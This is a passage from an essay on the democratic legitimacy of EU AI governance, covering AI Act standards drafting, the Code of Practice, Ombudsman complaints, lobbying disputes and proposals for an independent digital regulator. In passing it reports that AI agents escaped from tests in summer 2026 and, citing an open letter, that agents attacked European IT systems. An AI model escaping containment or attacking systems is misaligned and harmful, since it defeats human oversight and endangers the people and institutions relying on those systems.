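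The Commission makes similar choices. Some deployers of high-risk systems, such as public bodies, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The AI Office has drafted the form for this assessment, and Uuk reports that deployers must use it once it is final. A welfare office will probably look for the harms the form mentions and miss some it leaves out. No parliament votes on the form, though anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027.

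Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about the standards in July 2025. It argued that standards count as EU law after *James Elliott*, so their drafting should meet the same openness requirements as lawmaking. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings to be public.

The European Commission answered that it supervises the work closely. Seven of its officials are non-voting observers on the drafting committee, JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard on AI management systems because the standard's concept of risk differed from the Act's. It will review the final texts before giving them legal effect, and Parliament or a member state can still formally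 object afterwards.

The reply was much weaker on openness. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent, and the Commission held no documents showing whom the experts work for. The Commission argued that the ruling on free access to standards does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only after its reference appears in the Official Journal. That is a fair reading of the judgment, but it means that, apart from a public enquiry on the draft, the public gains a right to see the text only when it is too late to influence it.

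The two sides also disagree about who sits on the committee. The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 55 per cent of the members as coming from companies or consultancies. Both figures could be roughly right if some of the independents are consultants with corporate clients, but nobody can check this without knowing the experts' affiliations. The number of experts is a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting. The EU gives the European consumer organisation for standards about €1.37 million a year, which has to cover its work on all products.

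On 30 April 2026, Anjinho wrote to the Commission that important issues remained about the secrecy of agendas, minutes and membership, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She closed the case on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their texts. She still suggested that the Commission press the bodies to become more transparent.

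The decision clears the Commission of misconduct and supports the view that public officials keep control of the result. It does not require the standards bodies to open their meetings. Naming the experts' employers and clients publicly would take little effort and would resolve the most reasonable part of the complaint.

### Consent, flexibility and reach

Treaties have a democratic advantage over the AI Act. The Act binds companies in California and Tokyo, whose citizens elect nobody to the European Parliament, whereas a treaty gives their governments a say and binds no country that refuses to join. A treaty can also reach conduct outside the EU market. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Commissioner Virkkunen, who relies on this argument, promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. The EU also supports a plan to create an international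 organisation that would keep watch over the safety of AI. Finland and Norway lead the effort, and 20 more countries have put their names to it.

Requiring governments' consent protects those governments better than it protects the people affected by AI. The United States can stay outside a pact, which then does nothing for a European whose hospital is attacked by a rogue American AI agent. The requirement also gives the most reluctant participant the most influence over the wording. The Paris Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate", which reads like a product of such bargaining.

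Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, who study EU governance, offered a more ambitious defence of flexible rules in 2008. They described governments agreeing on broad goals, letting those closer to the problem choose the means, then comparing results and revising the goals. They argued that decision-makers gain legitimacy because they must justify their choices to well-informed peers. A code of practice could work like this for AI. After agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, its signatories could in principle have agreed on stricter containment within months, without waiting for a new law.

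The democratic case for negotiated rules depends on participants disclosing what they do and answering for it. The Code partly meets that condition, since the AI Office can demand documents from signatories. The Paris Call barely meets it, and a standards committee is not very open when its members are not allowed to reveal one another's affiliations.

Parliaments have less influence over all of these instruments than over a law. The European Parliament voted on the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it could only consent or refuse, not amend the text. Portugal's parliament had no vote on ratification, and no parliament had to approve the Paris Call. The public also had limited access to the convention's drafting. In 2023 the negotiating states moved the drafting into a group that excluded civil society organisations. Euractiv reported that the United States had requested the change.

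The Code of Practice has already left one legislator with few options for getting it corrected. The AI Act requires model providers to keep information on energy consumption, but the Code seems to excuse missing data in some cases. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to correct this. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violated the text of the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

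Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). No decision appears to be public. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code by implementing act, which would have involved the member states. The AI Omnibus has since removed that option. If Lagodinsky is right about the exemption, the Act still prevails over the Code, but someone has to enforce the Act against companies that followed the Code in good faith.

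### The dispute over who shaped the Code

The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to draft the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops. Few EU rules have had such broad formal consultation. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobby papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, as Kroet reported in April 2025. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions through an online tool.

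Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) shows that participating authors' organisations, which had an interest in the copyright chapter, considered the procedure flawed. Two months later, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting ended.

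The campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting, and announced a complaint to the Ombudsman alleging conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The allegation concerns the people who organised the process, so it would matter even if every chair was independent.

The Commission can reasonably defend consulting the companies, because only a few train the most advanced models and the drafters needed to know which tests are feasible. The companies also did not write the text, and Meta still found the final version too strict to sign. Meta's refusal is limited evidence that the companies lacked influence, however, because a company can win concessions and still refuse to sign.

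One change between drafts shows how hard it is to measure influence. The early drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every provider of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Companies had wanted a shorter list, so lobbying may explain the change. The Act may also explain it, because it defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and quite simple software can discriminate. There is good evidence of unequal access, but weaker evidence that it changed the rules. Full minutes of the providers' workshops would help to settle the question.

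The Act's permanent Advisory Forum could balance access in future. It advises the Commission and the AI Board on behalf of companies, civil society and researchers. It started slowly, and in April 2026 organisations and academics protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial members and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata as co-chair for commercial members.

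### The Commission as a political enforcer

Defenders of the Commission's role point out that elected politicians can hold it to account. Parliament approves the Commission when it takes office and can dismiss it with a two-thirds majority. A motion to dismiss von der Leyen's Commission failed in July 2025 by 360 votes to 175. In everyday politics, criticism matters more than the power to dismiss. Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat member of Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Members have also urged the Commission to enforce the Digital Markets Act more strictly and not to bow to American pressure (Agence Europe, *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*).

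However, regulators who answer to politicians can come under political influence. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argues that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog, because it proposes the laws, conducts trade policy and depends on the member states it is supposed to discipline. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) adds that evaluating its own laws can bias the Commission's judgement.

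Political influence can also push towards too much enforcement. Verfassungsblog (2025) gives the example of the former commissioner Thierry Breton, whose open letters to platforms such as X often left it unclear whether he was writing as a politician or a regulator. A company has reason to distrust an investigation by a regulator who campaigns against it in public.

The Commission also refused a request for X's report on its compliance with the Digital Services Act, citing a general presumption against disclosure. The European Ombudsman found maladministration and maintained the finding after the Commission declined to assess whether the report could be disclosed. If the Commission treats developers' safety reports the same way, Parliament and the public will struggle to judge whether the AI Office is too lenient.

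#### An independent regulator

Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, count 171 EU digital laws, enforced by 315 bodies under 597 overlapping mandates. Kai Zenner runs Voss's office in Parliament, and Maria Koomen is an independent analyst. They want to move enforcement into a Digital Enforcement Agency (the name reported in Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, 2026). They would use the next long-term budget to build it on the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which already manages EU funding programmes. This would separate decisions on fines from trade talks.

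The plan has a legal weakness. The EU's 2003 regulation on executive agencies bars the Commission from giving them tasks that require discretion in turning political choices into action. Deciding whether to withdraw a frontier model would almost certainly require such discretion. The legislators could change the regulation, but the treaties would still limit how much discretion they could hand over.

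Bruegel considers the Digital Services Act an ideal candidate for an independent authority, partly because the law is politically sensitive. But Bruegel's *How can political European Commission be effective digital watchdog* warns that moving the AI Act to one would face legal hurdles and deprive the Commission of expertise it needs to write new proposals in a fast-changing field. Separating the teams inside the Commission, as CERRE more modestly suggests, would be quicker, but the final decision would still be taken jointly by the commissioners, including the one responsible for trade. CERRE's bolder option is to split the Commission into a geopolitical executive, a regulatory authority and an agency for the internal market.

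An independent regulator would also be less accountable to voters. Parliament could question its director but could not dismiss them for unpopular decisions, since the reform would be meant to prevent that. This is easier to accept when the regulator is checking whether a chatbot carries a label than when it is deciding how much risk Europeans should accept from a new model. An agency could instead prepare cases and publish its findings, and the Commission would have to explain publicly any refusal to follow them. This would keep some independence and some accountability to voters.

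#### The open letter of November 2026

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain addressed their open letter to the European Council, the heads of state and government, and were joined by the members of Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and that AI agents have attacked European IT systems. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with every other step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

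Addressing the letter to the leaders is awkward because the treaties forbid the Commission to take instructions from any government. The leaders cannot order it to fine OpenAI, and a power to do so would also let them order it to spare Mistral. The letter's second request avoids this problem because governments help decide the budget that pays for technical staff. The signatories are right that a supervisor who cannot verify a company's figures can enforce little.

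### Unelected judges

In *Van Gend en Loos* the Court of Justice reasoned that individuals who defend their own rights supervise governments effectively, alongside the Commission. Lawsuits have democratic merit because a person without lobbyists or allies in Parliament can still force a decision. A judge must decide every admissible claim and give reasons in public, whereas the Commission may drop a case without explanation. But many people cannot afford to sue, and judges' independence is less secure in some member states than in others. In 2021 the Court ruled that Poland's disciplinary system for judges broke EU law.

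National judges may also interpret the same law differently. Until the Court of Justice settles what Article 86 means in a preliminary ruling, job applicants in Munich and Lisbon could have different rights under a text that their representatives adopted together.

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that elected politicians can hardly correct a Court of Justice ruling based on the EU treaties, because changing the treaties takes the agreement of every member state. The objection has less force for the AI Act, which is ordinary legislation. If judges read Article 86 more broadly than legislators intended, Parliament and the Council can amend it, as they amended other parts of the Act in 2026. They could not override a ruling based on the Charter of Fundamental Rights in this way, because the Charter has the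 same legal force as the treaties.
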